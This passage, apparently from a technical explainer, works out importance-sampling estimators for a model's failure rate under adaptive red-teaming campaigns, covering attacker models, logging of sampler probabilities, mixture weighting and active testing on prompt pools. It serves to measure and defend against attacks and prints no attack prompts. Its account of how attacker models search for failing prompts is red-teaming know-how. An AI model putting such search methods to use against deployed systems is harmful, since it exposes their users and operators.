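- For some η > 0, the sum Σ f(x) · D(x)^(2+η)/qₜ(x)^(1+η) stays below one fixed bound in every round. This stops the attacker from making a failing prompt ever rarer relative to D.

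Then √n · (p̂ − p) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance V*, so the standard error after n rounds is about √(V*/n). The theorem doesn't require large batches, so the attacker may update after every prompt. In Delyon and Portier's simulations with 100,000 draws, frequent small updates gave better estimates than a few large ones.

Their best-known claim is that an attacker that has to find a good proposal asymptotically reaches the same V* as an "oracle" that used it from the start. Suppose the toy attacker makes ten uniform draws and then uses the C-heavy proposal from then on. After 100 draws, its standard error is 64% larger than the oracle's, but after 10,000 draws, the difference is less than 1%. Exploration therefore still increases the standard error for a red team limited to a few hundred queries.

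The oracle result also requires much stricter conditions than unbiasedness does. The proposals must come from a family with adjustable parameters in a closed, bounded range, and the second condition above must hold across the whole family. At each update, the attacker must choose the parameters that minimise a loss estimated from all its weighted draws so far. That loss must vary continuously with the parameters and have a single best setting, and both the loss and its weighted square must stay within bounds. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning is unlikely to meet these conditions, because training moves its parameters a step at a time and many different settings of a neural network behave alike. Its weighted average is still unbiased, but is not guaranteed to become as precise as the oracle's.

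The toy attacker doesn't qualify either if it applies its original rule after every round, because it goes back to uniform draws after each miss. Its standard error after 100 rounds is about 0.0008, compared with 0.0003 for an attacker that always uses the C-heavy proposal. But the toy attacker's estimate still converges to p. Lapeyre and Lelong (2018) prove a law of large numbers for proposals that never converge in *A framework for adaptive Monte-Carlo procedures*. The main condition is that the running average of the proposals' variances stays bounded.

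Without some condition of this kind, an estimate can be unbiased and still converge to the wrong number. *Consistent Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling and Controlled Diffusions* (Thijssen and Kappen, 2016) constructs a case in which the proposal drifts steadily away from the region that matters. Every term has the right expected value, about 0.71, but the average goes to zero. The same thing happens in red teaming if the attacker draws type C with probability 1/(t + 1)² in round t. The expected score is 0.01 in every round, because the weights grow as the hits become rarer. But the expected number of hits in an endless campaign is only 0.64, so the estimated failure probability ends up near zero in almost every such campaign. The paper shows that the average converges to the truth if the support condition holds and some moment of the scores higher than the first is bounded across all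 rounds.

### What the red team has to record

The estimate in the proof uses the attacker's probability of drawing each find, the number of attempts, and the probability of each find under D.

The probability of drawing a prompt is easiest to save when the prompt is drawn. Marchant and Rubinstein's algorithm stores the importance weight with each item and its verdict. For an attacker model, the number to save is the probability the sampler actually used.

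Standard software doesn't always report that number. According to the *v1 guide* for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, the log-probabilities it returns by default come straight from the model, before adjustments such as temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The user has to change a setting to get the adjusted values. Suppose that at each of 50 steps the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the sampler runs at a temperature of 0.5. The sampler then picks the likelier token with probability 0.988. A prompt made of the 50 likelier tokens has a 0.54 probability of being drawn, but the default log-probabilities give 0.005, so the resulting weight would be about a hundred times too large.

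Recomputing the probabilities later can also introduce errors. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, 2026) studies training systems in which one program samples the text and another computes the updates, and the two assign different probabilities to the same tokens. *Jackpot* (2026) lists other sources of mismatch, including data from an outdated version of the model and samplers that run a compressed copy of it. A discrepancy of 1% per token, always in the same direction, would compound to a factor of seven over 200 tokens. Killian truncates the largest corrections, which stabilises training but introduces some bias. An evaluator who wants an unbiased estimate needs the sampler's own probabilities.

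The number of attempts, n, has to include the misses, even though they add nothing to the sum of the scores. If an attacker draws uniformly and the team averages the weights of the hits alone, the team's estimate is 0.03 instead of 0.01. Repeated prompts also count each time. When Marchant and Rubinstein draw an item again, they reuse its stored label, but the item still enters the average twice.

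The weights of the misses don't affect the estimate, since each is multiplied by zero, but they are worth keeping because a later review may turn a miss into a failure. The team may also want to reuse the campaign to estimate a different kind of failure, which Marchant and Rubinstein allow if the proposals also covered the prompts that matter for the new estimate.

A team may leave out early rounds if it chooses the rule for doing so in advance. Thijssen and Kappen show that always discarding the first half of a campaign preserves convergence, but their proof no longer applies if the results determine the cut-off. In the toy campaign, dropping round 1 only when it found no failure raises the expected estimate to 0.0133.

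The remaining requirement is that someone can compute the probabilities under D. If only relative probabilities are available, the self-normalised estimator can be used, and Delyon and Portier's central limit theorem covers it too. They recommend it even when the exact probabilities are known, because it did far better in their simulations, which estimated the centre of a bell curve. That advice doesn't carry over to a rare failure. Their formula for the ideal proposal implies that, for the self-normalised estimator, half the draws should be harmless prompts, however rare the failure is. In the toy C-heavy proposal, only a tenth of draws are harmless types. With 100 draws from it, the self-normalised estimator's standard error would be about 0.004, compared with 0.0003 for the ordinary weighted average. Parulekar and Liu avoid computing D(x) by searching among the model's internal activations,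 but their guarantee holds only as far as their fitted model of those activations is accurate.

If nobody kept records during the search, the team can freeze what it learned into an explicit proposal and draw a fresh sample from that. The ordinary proof for independent draws then applies, but the search results don't contribute to the estimate. Lapeyre and Lelong compare this approach with the adaptive method. If both phases are equally long, the frozen version needs twice as many draws as the adaptive one.

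### Samplers that cut off unlikely tokens

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a nonzero probability, so an attacker model could in principle write any prompt. But many samplers make some prompts impossible. For example, top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 picks only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. NVIDIA's model card for one model recommends this threshold for local deployment.

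The losses from cutting up to 5% of the probability at each token accumulate. If each step removes the full 5%, after 20 tokens the sampler can reach only prompts that together had 36% of the original probability. The other 64% belonged to prompts that now have q(x) = 0, and the estimate misses any failures among them. An attacker that always writes its single most likely prompt is the extreme case, because every other prompt has probability zero.

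The simplest remedy is to sample from the full vocabulary. Another is a defensive mixture, in which the attacker draws from D with probability δ and from q otherwise. Every draw then has probability (1 − δ) · q(x) + δ · D(x), whichever distribution produced it, so no weight can exceed 1/δ.

Training can make some prompts extremely unlikely without reducing their probability to zero. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an attacker based on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model learned by reinforcement from its successes. The successful attacks were less varied than its attacks overall, so reinforcing them narrowed its range. Halving the learning rate prevented this. A narrowed attacker still technically meets the support condition, and its estimate is still unbiased. But it will almost never find a failure outside its usual range, and any it does find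 will have an enormous weight. Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage.

### Candidates discarded before the query

Queries to a large target cost money, so an attacker may draft several prompts and filter out some before sending any, which changes the proposal distribution. If a draft passes the filter with probability Z, a prompt x that passes reaches the target with probability q(x)/Z instead of q(x). The correct weight is therefore Z · D(x)/q(x), and a team that leaves out Z overestimates p by a factor of 1/Z.

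Suppose the uniform attacker discards every type A draft. Then Z = 2/3, and half of the prompts it sends are of type C. Scoring each hit at the old weight of 0.03 gives an average of 0.015. Multiplying that weight by Z lowers the score per hit to 0.02 and returns the average to 0.01.

Z is usually unknown, but it can be estimated from the number of discarded drafts. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) does this for single tokens that must satisfy a constraint, and the same mathematics works for whole prompts. The method is to keep drafting until a second prompt survives, send only the first survivor, and count all the drafts discarded along the way. If that count is n, 1/(n + 1) is an unbiased estimate of Z. The simpler estimate, one divided by the number of drafts up to the first survivor, is biased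 and averages 0.81 instead of 0.67 in the toy case.

Exactly n discarded drafts occur with probability (n + 1) · Z² · (1 − Z)ⁿ. The estimate, 1/(n + 1), cancels the factor n + 1, so its expected value is Z² · Σ(1 − Z)ⁿ = Z. The number of discarded drafts is independent of which prompt survived, so multiplying D(x)/q(x) by the estimate gives a weight that is right on average. Further runs reduce the noise, and drafting takes little compute compared with querying the target.

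This works only if the filter never discards a prompt on which the target would fail. Otherwise, the filtered distribution gives some failing prompts zero probability, and no value of Z can restore them.

Forced output formats have a similar effect inside a prompt. The sampler blocks every token that would break the format and rescales the remaining probabilities at each step, so the log has to contain the rescaled values. Lipkin and colleagues warn that these local adjustments distort the probabilities of whole strings. The distortion is acceptable for an importance sampler as long as q is computed from the rescaled probabilities and the format doesn't rule out any prompt that would make the model fail.

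Importance weights are harder to compute when the attacker writes several drafts and sends the most promising one. The probability of sending a given prompt, q(x), then depends on the other drafts, so it becomes a sum over all the sets of other drafts the attacker might have written.

### Attackers that reason before they write

Reasoning models create the same difficulty on a larger scale. The attacker writes a reasoning text z and then the prompt x, and the log records the joint probability q(z, x) of that path. But many different reasoning texts can lead to the same prompt, so the probability of the prompt is q(x) = Σ q(z, x), summed over every possible reasoning text, which is infeasible to compute.

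The way around it is to weight the pair (z, x) instead of the prompt alone. The evaluator chooses any distribution r(z|x) over reasoning texts that sums to 1 for each prompt, and uses the weight

D(x) · r(z|x)/q(z, x).

The expected score is then

Σ q(z, x) · f(x) · D(x) · r(z|x)/q(z, x) = Σ D(x) · f(x) · Σ r(z|x) = p,

because the inner sum over z equals 1. All these probabilities can depend on the history, so the round-by-round proof still goes through. The support condition now applies to pairs, so q(z, x) must be positive wherever D(x), r(z|x) and the chance of failure all are. The reverse isn't necessary. If r gives some path zero probability, a find that arrives by that path simply scores zero.

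*Recursive Monte Carlo and Variational Inference with Auxiliary Variables* (Lew, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2022) develops the general theory. It shows that r(z|x)/q(z, x) is an unbiased estimate of 1/q(x), and that a poor choice of r adds variance but no bias. The best r is the attacker's own distribution of reasoning given the finished prompt, which makes the weight exactly D(x)/q(x) on every path.

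A small example shows how much the choice matters. Half the time, the attacker decides in its reasoning to target type C, then writes a C prompt with probability 0.98. The other half, it decides to explore, then writes a C prompt with probability 0.02. Overall, q(C) = 0.5 and the exact weight is 0.02.

| r for "target C" / "explore" | Weight after "target C" | Weight after "explore" | Expected score | Standard deviation of one score |
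|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.0102 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.050 |
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.0184 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.013 |
| 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

In the top row, r is the probability of each line of reasoning before the attacker writes the prompt. The weight then simplifies to D(x)/q(x|z), which treats the reasoning as part of the history. This weight is unbiased, and it is convenient because the log already contains q(x|z). But half the expected score comes from C prompts that the attacker wrote while exploring, which happens once in a hundred draws. The imbalance would be far worse with a real reasoning model, because its reasoning often almost completely determines the prompt.

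A better r has to predict the reasoning from the finished prompt. An evaluator could show a second language model that prompt, ask what reasoning led to it, and use the probability the model assigns to the attacker's actual reasoning text. Small errors in these predictions multiply over a long text. Lew and colleagues saw this in a sampler with a chain of hidden steps. Their simple method for guessing the steps began to lose accuracy after 15 to 25 steps, while one that tracked many candidate chains at once kept improving. They also applied the approach to a clustering program that makes hundreds of hidden merging decisions. On 1,000 strings from Medicare records, it found every typo and gave far more stable estimates than the standard method.

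A reasoning text can run to thousands of tokens, so guessing it is much harder than either of these. If the company that runs the attacker model hides the reasoning, the evaluator can't compute q(z, x) at all.

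## What happens if earlier prompts are reweighted by the whole campaign?

So far, each prompt's weight has depended only on the proposal that produced it, which can give a single successful prompt an extremely large weight. Suppose that by round 40 an attacker writes almost nothing but role-play prompts, then by chance writes a different kind of prompt that works. The attacker may have written such prompts routinely in round 1, but the weight depends only on round 40, when they were very unlikely. Mixture weighting divides by the prompt's average probability across all the campaign's proposals, so the same prompt gets an ordinary weight. This usually makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate is no longer unbiased if the attacker learns.

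### Two ways to weight the same draws

The method comes from computer graphics. In *Optimally Combining Sampling Techniques for Monte Carlo Rendering*, Veach and Guibas (1995) combined samples from several distributions, each suited to a different difficult part of the same calculation. They fixed the distributions in advance, and the discussion here starts with that case.

Suppose a red team decides beforehand to draw once from the uniform proposal and once from the C-heavy one. Separate weighting uses each draw's own proposal to compute its weight, while mixture weighting uses the average of the two proposals for both draws. That average gives type C a probability of (0.33 + 0.90)/2 = 0.617, so a type C hit scores 0.01/0.617 = 0.0162, whichever proposal produced it.

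| Draw | Chance of a hit | Score per hit, separate | Expected score | Score per hit, mixture | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.0162 | 0.0054 |
| C-heavy | 0.90 | 0.0111 | 0.0100 | 0.0162 | 0.0146 |

Both methods average 0.01 over the two draws. With separate weights, each draw has the right expected score by itself. With mixture weighting, the uniform draw's expected score is 0.0046 too low and the C-heavy draw's is 0.0046 too high.

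The errors always cancel when the proposals are fixed. Write q̄(x) for the average of the n proposals. The expected estimate is

(1/n) · Σₜ Σₓ qₜ(x) · f(x) · D(x)/q̄(x).

Summing over the rounds first turns (1/n) · Σₜ qₜ(x) into q̄(x), which cancels the denominator and leaves Σ D(x) · f(x) = p.

Mixture weighting also relaxes the support condition, because only the average distribution has to cover the failing prompts. Suppose one attacker never tries type C and another draws it 90% of the time. Separate weights give an expected estimate of 0.005, because the first attacker's estimate is always zero. Mixture weighting gives 0.01. A red team can therefore pool specialists who each miss some kinds of failure, as long as together they cover them all.

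### Why the variance is never larger

In the example, the standard error falls from 0.0073 with separate weights to 0.0045 with mixture weighting. Elvira, Martino and colleagues (2015), in *Generalized Multiple Importance Sampling*, prove that for fixed proposals with finite variance, mixture weighting never has the larger variance. The improvement comes in two steps:

1. Suppose the team picks a proposal at random before each draw. The variance depends on Σ f(x) · D(x)²/q(x), and one divided by an average is never more than the average of the reciprocals. Replacing each q by q̄ can therefore only reduce the variance. In the example, the standard error falls from 0.0073 to 0.0056.
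2. Using each proposal a fixed number of times removes the luck in which proposals come up. That reduces the standard error from 0.0056 to 0.0045.

The difference can be far larger. Elvira and colleagues draw one sample from each of two bell curves, centred at −3 and 3, to estimate the total probability of a target distribution that is the average of the two curves. The estimate's variance is about 5 × 10¹⁴ with separate weights and zero with mixture weighting, because every mixture weight equals 1.

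The theorem compares two ways of weighting the same draws, so a poor proposal can still harm the estimate. Two C-heavy draws would have had a standard error of 0.0024. Owen and Zhou showed in 2000 how to limit the damage when nobody knows which proposal on a list is best. Their method keeps the combined estimate's variance within a known factor of the best proposal's, as He and Owen explain in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014). The result relies on control variates, quantities with a known average that an evaluator can use to cancel some of the noise. An equal mixture gives the best worst-case guarantee but is conservative when the list is long, so He and Owen optimise each proposal's share of the mixture.

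Other rules can have lower variance than mixture weighting. Veach and Guibas bounded how much any other rule could improve on it, but they assumed that no weight is negative. *Optimal multiple importance sampling* (2019) derives the rule with the least variance, which sometimes uses negative weights and improves on mixture weighting by more than that bound allows.

### What it costs to compute

Mixture weighting requires the probability of every prompt under every proposal, not just the one that generated it, so the sampler's log of its own probabilities is not enough. A campaign of 500 rounds with one prompt each requires 250,000 probability calculations, compared with 500 for separate weights. For a prompted attacker model, each calculation means loading the history from one round and scoring a prompt from another. For an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, the team has to save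 a copy of the model at every update.

None of this takes any more queries to the target. If those are the main expense, Elvira and colleagues recommend the full mixture.

A cheaper option is to split the proposals into groups and average only within each group. Elvira, Martino and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Multiple Importance Sampling Estimators*, prove that for fixed proposals the variance then lies between those of the separate and full-mixture estimates. They tested this with 4,096 proposals, estimating the mean of a distribution with five peaks:

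| Group size | Mean squared error | Probability calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (separate weights) | 6.81 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 32,768 |
| 64 | 0.76 | 262,144 |
| 4,096 (full mixture) | 0.74 | 16,777,216 |

Random groups of 64 gave almost the full benefit with 98.4% fewer calculations.

### When the proposals adapt

Cornuet, Marin and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling*, applied mixture weighting to a search that learns. Their method, known as AMIS, repeats three steps:

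1. Draw a batch from the current proposal.
2. Recalculate the weight of every draw so far, old and new, using the average of all the proposals so far.
3. Fit the next proposal to all the weighted draws.

AMIS was designed for population genetics, where evaluating the target at a single point is slow, so throwing away old draws is wasteful. A red team that pays for every response is in a similar position. On a banana-shaped test distribution, AMIS had a lower mean squared error for all 18 measured quantities than the same kind of search with separate weights, although each method was run only ten times.

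But Cornuet and colleagues point out that the estimate is no longer unbiased. With separate weights, the score for round 1 is final before round 2 begins, as the martingale proof requires. In AMIS, the score for round 1 also depends on the proposal in round 2, which the attacker chose because of what happened in round 1, so the denominator depends on the draw it is supposed to correct.

The toy campaign, in which the attacker switches to the C-heavy proposal only after a hit, is small enough to work out exactly.

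| Round 1 | Round 2 | Probability | Estimate, separate weights | Estimate, mixture weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hit | hit | 0.300 | 0.0206 | 0.0162 |
| hit | miss | 0.033 | 0.0150 | 0.0081 |
| miss | hit | 0.222 | 0.0150 | 0.0150 |
| miss | miss | 0.444 | 0 | 0 |

The expected estimate under mixture weighting is 0.00486 + 0.00027 + 0.00333 = 0.00847, about 15% below the true value of 0.01.

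A comparison with the fixed design shows where the missing 15% goes. In the fixed design, mixture weighting takes 0.0138 off a uniform hit, which happens a third of the time, so the expected loss is 0.0046. It adds 0.0051 to a C-heavy hit, which happens 90% of the time, so the expected gain is also 0.0046. In the adaptive campaign, the attacker uses the C-heavy proposal only after a hit in round 1. Whenever the attacker uses it, the loss of 0.0138 is therefore certain, while the expected gain is still 0.0046.

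The direction of the bias depends on how the attacker learns. If the attacker switched to the C-heavy proposal after a *miss* and stayed uniform after a hit, the expected estimate would be 0.0115, 15% too high. Most red teams do more of what worked, so the toy example suggests that mixture weighting will tend to underestimate the failure rate.

Fixing each weight at the time of the draw, using the average of the proposals up to that point, doesn't solve the problem. Round 1 then has the right expected score, but round 2's is still too high. Round 1 no longer has a shortfall to offset that excess, so the estimate averages 0.0108.

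### What has been proved

The mixture estimate in the toy campaign is biased but consistent, which is easy to see after grouping its terms by prompt. Each failing prompt contributes its probability under D, multiplied by

(number of times the attacker drew it) / (sum of its probabilities over all the rounds).

If the denominator, which is the number of draws that the proposals predicted, grows without limit, the ratio converges to 1, even when the attacker learns. The toy model fails on only one type, so the whole estimate converges to 0.01. The same argument works for any finite list of failing prompts, provided the attacker keeps giving each of them enough probability. But it is of little use for a real campaign, because there are so many possible prompts that the attacker will never draw most of the failing ones.

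Cornuet and colleagues could prove convergence only when the number of rounds is fixed and the last batch grows without limit, so that the earlier batches stop mattering.

Marin, Pudlo and Sedki (2014), in *Consistency of the Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling*, proved consistency for a modified version. The attacker chooses each new proposal using only the latest batch, with separate weights, and the evaluator applies mixture weighting once, at the end. The batch sizes N₁, N₂, … must grow fast enough for the sum of 1/Nₜ to be finite. The proof has three parts:

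1. As the batches grow, each fitted proposal becomes more accurate, and the sequence converges to an ideal proposal.
2. An imaginary estimate that divides every draw by the ideal proposal's probability converges to the truth.
3. The average of the actual proposals approaches the ideal one, so the difference between the real estimate and the imaginary one disappears.

Batch sizes of 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on satisfy the growth condition, while 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on narrowly fail it. On the first schedule, ten rounds take 385 prompts and twenty take 2,870. The proof also assumes a family of proposals with adjustable parameters whose ideal values are averages under the target distribution. A prompted language model that rereads its history doesn't meet this assumption. The result also concerns endless campaigns, so it doesn't remove the bias from a short one.

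In *Enhanced Convergence Rates of Adaptive Importance Sampling with Recycling Schemes via Quasi-Monte Carlo Methods*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) added a rate of convergence for the modified version. Under further conditions on the proposals, the typical error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the average batch size. An attacker that updates after every prompt has an average batch size of one however long it runs, so this bound never shrinks. If the batches grow in proportion to the round number, halving the bound takes about sixteen times as many prompts, compared with four times as many for independent sampling.

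Chen and colleagues also proved a rate close to the reciprocal of the average batch size itself, by replacing random numbers with more evenly spread ones (quasi-Monte Carlo). Their proof requires smooth functions. A token sampler's output jumps from one token to another as the underlying random number changes, so the faster rate doesn't apply to prompts.

The theory is much simpler for separate weights. Thijssen and Kappen's consistency proof allows any method of adaptation and any batch size, including one, as long as the scores satisfy its moment condition. They still expect mixture weighting to perform better in most applications, because a few huge weights from a poor early proposal can dominate an estimate that uses separate weights.

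### Reducing the variance without adding bias

Thijssen and Kappen's own remedy is to keep separate weights but discard the early rounds, when the proposals were worst. In their tests on random paths, this performed very similarly to mixture weighting with a fraction of the computation. They tried always discarding the first half, and also choosing the cut-off that makes the remaining weights look most even. The second method uses the data more efficiently, but their consistency proof doesn't cover it.

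Another option is to keep every round but give later rounds more weight. The best combination weights each round by one over its variance, but the variances are unknown. Estimating them from rare failures is dangerous because a batch with no hits has an estimated variance of zero and would get unlimited weight. In *The Square Root Rule for Adaptive Importance Sampling*, Owen and Zhou propose weighting round k by √k. These weights are fixed in advance, so the estimate stays unbiased. If round k's variance is proportional to k raised to a power between −1 and 0, the combined estimate's variance is at most 9/8 of the lowest achievable.

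The table compares these methods on the campaign from the previous section, which had ten uniform draws followed by ninety C-heavy ones. The switch happens at a preset time, so every method is unbiased.

| Use of the 100 draws | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Separate weights, all rounds equal | 0.00055 |
| Separate weights, first half discarded | 0.00047 |
| Separate weights, square root rule | 0.00038 |
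| Mixture weighting | 0.00038 |
| Separate weights, first ten rounds discarded | 0.00035 |

The square root rule matches mixture weighting and needs only the separate weights. Discarding exactly the ten uniform rounds does slightly better, but requires knowing beforehand when the attacker will improve. If the attacker had chosen when to switch based on its results, the first three methods would still be unbiased, but mixture weighting would not. Discarding everything before the switch would also be unbiased, as long as the switch always comes before the last round, because each later score has expected value p given the results that triggered the switch.

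A red team that runs several attackers in parallel can also use mixture weighting safely within each round. All the proposals for that round are fixed given the history, so the round's average score has expected value p and the martingale proof applies again. Several adaptive methods that Elvira and colleagues review average over the proposals of a single round this way. Doing so also keeps the computation per round constant.

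Cornuet and colleagues also mention the solution of choosing all the proposals in a separate learning run. Conditional on that run, the main run's proposals are fixed, so mixture weighting is unbiased. The drawback, as with freezing a proposal after the search, is that the queries in the learning run don't count towards the estimate.

### Choosing for a short campaign

An unbiased estimator is little use to a team that runs one short campaign if that campaign's estimate is likely to be far from p. Root-mean-square error gives a fairer comparison because it includes both bias and random variation. The table below shows this error when the toy attacker applies its rule after every round.

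| Rounds | Error, separate weights | Error, mixture weighting | Bias of mixture weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0092 | 0.0079 | −15% |
| 10 | 0.0030 | 0.0024 | −4% |
| 100 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 | −0.3% |

Mixture weighting has the smaller error at every campaign length, even after two rounds, when its bias is largest. That bias, 0.0015, is small compared with the random error of 0.0077, and it shrinks much faster than the random error as the campaign gets longer.

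If the team runs many short campaigns and averages their estimates, the random error shrinks but the bias of the mixture estimate remains. With two-round campaigns, separate weights give the smaller error once the team averages eleven or more. Averaging a hundred would reduce the standard error of the separate-weight estimate to 0.0009, while the mixture estimate would still be centred on 0.00847. Separate weights are therefore better for a red team that restarts its attacker often, while mixture weighting is likely to be more accurate for one long campaign.

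The bias in the toy example may not be typical. Bias depends on how strongly one result changes the next proposal, and a real attacker may react far more sharply to its first success. A team can measure the bias by simulation, using an artificial target whose failure probability it sets. The team runs the attacker against that target many times and subtracts the known probability from the average mixture estimate. This requires attacker computation but no queries to the real model.

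Mixture weighting can also limit the effect of rare, heavily weighted finds. If the team spends a preset tenth of its rounds drawing from D, the average proposal becomes a defensive mixture, and no weight in the campaign can exceed 10. With separate weights, those rounds wouldn't cap the weights of finds from other rounds. The cap makes the estimate much steadier but doesn't remove the bias.

A team that has saved its proposals can calculate both estimates from the same campaign without sending another prompt. A large gap between them often means that a few heavily weighted finds account for most of the separate-weight estimate. The team should decide which estimate to report before seeing either, because routinely reporting the lower one would bias the result even if both methods were unbiased.

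## How does this work when prompts come from a fixed pool?

Many evaluators never write a prompt. They have a file of logged user prompts, and the search consists of choosing which ones to run through the model and the judge. This avoids the problem of computing D(x). If the file is a random sample of N prompts from D, each prompt counts for 1/N, and the team estimates the failure rate of the pool:

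R = (1/N) · Σ f(xᵢ), summed over all N prompts.

A fixed pool causes a different problem. Once the team has a verdict on a prompt, it would rather use the next query on a new one, so the searcher stops drawing the old one. From round 2 on, some prompts have zero probability of being drawn, and the support condition can fail.

Randomness in the model's responses doesn't complicate the proofs. Each prompt gets only one response, so it makes no difference whether the model writes it during the search or beforehand, and the proofs can treat all N verdicts as fixed.

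### Why ordinary weights fail

Suppose a pool has three prompts, A, B and C, and the model fails only on A, so R = 1/3. The team tests two of them. The first draw picks A with probability 0.50 and B and C with probability 0.25 each. The second draw is uniform over the two remaining prompts.

The raw failure rate is 1/2 if the team tests A, which happens 75% of the time, and zero otherwise. Its expected value is 0.375, which is too high because the first draw favours A.

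The ordinary importance weight in a pool is 1/(N · q). For A this is 1/(3 × 0.50) = 0.667 in either round. The expected score in round 1 is 0.50 × 0.667 = 1/3, which is correct. In round 2 it is 1/3 if A is still in the pool and zero if A is gone, so it averages 1/6. Averaging the two rounds gives an expected estimate of 0.25.

In a pool of any size, the expected score in each round is (R − F)/N, where F is the number of failures already found. The expected score therefore falls further below the true rate, R/N, as the team finds more failures. A team that tested every prompt in a large pool in random order and used these weights would report about half the true rate.

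Marchant and Rubinstein avoid the problem by allowing repeats, but each repeat uses up a draw without adding information. A searcher that concentrates on a few promising prompts will often draw the same ones again.

### The plain estimator

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, showed how to keep the ban on repeats. They focused mainly on active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label for training, but their estimators work equally well for testing a finished model.

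The shortfall in each round is known exactly, because the team knows which failures it has already found. The score for round t can therefore include them:

Yₜ = f(xₜ)/(N · qₜ(xₜ)) + (1/N) · [f(x₁) + … + f(xₜ₋₁)].

The first term estimates what the untested prompts contribute to R, and the second term is what the tested prompts contribute. The expected value of Yₜ is R given any history, so the running total of Yₜ − R is again a martingale. The plain estimator is the average of Y₁ to Yₙ.

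The plain estimator is unbiased, but it gives too much weight to failures found early. With uniform selection, a failure found in round t has weight 1 + (n − 2t + 1)/N, although the order of the tests carries no information. Suppose the team tests all three prompts in random order. The team then knows that R is 1/3, but the plain estimate is 5/9 if A came first, 1/3 if A came second and 1/9 if A came last.

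### The levelled estimator

Later scores deserve more weight because they contain more known verdicts and less guesswork. Any weighted average of the Yₜ is unbiased as long as the weights are fixed in advance. Farquhar and colleagues weight round t by

cₜ = N(N − n)/[(N − t)(N − t + 1)].

These weights add up to n. Collecting everything that multiplies each verdict gives the levelled estimator:

R̂ = (1/n) · Σ vₜ · f(xₜ), where vₜ = 1 + (N − n)/(N − t) · [1/((N − t + 1) · qₜ(xₜ)) − 1].

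At the start of round t, N − t + 1 prompts are untested, so the term in square brackets compares the actual selection probability with a uniform one. If selection is uniform, this term is zero, every weight is 1 and the estimate is the raw rate. The factor in front of the brackets falls to zero as n approaches N, so a team that tests the whole pool gets exactly R.

In the example, A has weight 5/6 if the team tests it first and 1 if it tests it second.

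| Order of tests | Probability | Raw rate | Ordinary weights | Plain | Levelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B or C | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| B or C, then A | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B and C only | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The standard error is 0.204 for the plain estimator and 0.195 for the levelled one. Testing two prompts chosen uniformly would give 0.236. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the proposals, the levelled estimator never has a larger variance than the plain one. They also show that the ideal searcher, which picks at random from the remaining failing prompts, makes both estimators exactly equal to R.

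Since n appears in the levelled weights, the team has to choose the number of tests before it starts.

### Prompts with no chance of selection

For both estimators, the support condition now applies to the untested prompts, so each untested prompt that would produce a failure needs some chance of selection in every round. As before, the estimate misses failures that the searcher can never pick. If a pool of 10,000 prompts contains 100 failures and the searcher can never pick 20 of them, the estimate averages 0.008 instead of 0.010.

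A searcher that always tests the prompt with the highest score breaks this condition in almost every round. In the three-prompt pool, the levelled estimate is 1/3 if the rule tests A and then B, 1/4 if it tests B and then A, and zero if it tests B and then C. Repeating the campaign gives the same estimate, since the rule makes the same choices every time.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to randomise such a rule. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so higher-scoring prompts are more likely to be picked but every prompt can still be picked. Epsilon-greedy picks uniformly from the untested prompts with a small probability ε and otherwise follows the original rule. Epsilon-greedy is a defensive mixture for a pool, and it limits the levelled weights to at most 1/ε.

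Epsilon-greedy makes the estimate unbiased but can waste most of the tests. Suppose a team runs 500 tests on a pool of 10,000 prompts with ε = 0.1. If the rule's top choice in round 1 fails, that failure has a weight of only 0.05, while a failure on any other prompt has a weight of about 9.6. The nine tenths of tests that use the rule's top choice therefore contribute very little. Unless those tests find a large share of all the failures in the pool, the estimate is about as precise as one from 50 uniform draws. A softmax that spreads the probability over many promising prompts avoids this problem.

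### Active testing of language models

Active testing uses a model's predictions to choose which test items to label, then corrects for that choice. The expensive part is usually the label, which is a correct answer or a person's verdict. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) applied active testing with the levelled estimator to Llama-2 and Gemma-3 models. The tasks were four kinds of text classification, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, and a multiple-choice knowledge test. The pools held between 2,200 and 10,000 items.

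A second model, the surrogate, predicts the right answer to each item. The searcher favours items where the target model would do badly if the surrogate's prediction were correct. Earlier versions of active testing retrained the surrogate after each label. Berrada and colleagues give it a few randomly chosen labelled examples at the start and never update it. Earlier verdicts therefore don't affect the selection, except that the searcher skips items it has already tested. With up to 400 labels, the estimate's squared error was a median of 32% lower than with uniform sampling, across models, datasets and budgets. Uniform sampling would need nearly 50% more labels to match that.

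The method failed on the film reviews when the 70-billion-parameter Llama model served as both surrogate and target, because some items were mislabelled. Of the 45 items on which the target appeared to do worst, 75% had wrong labels, and the problem disappeared after the team removed the 136 worst-looking items. A mislabelled item looks like a failure where the surrogate predicted none, so it probably had a low selection probability and a large weight.

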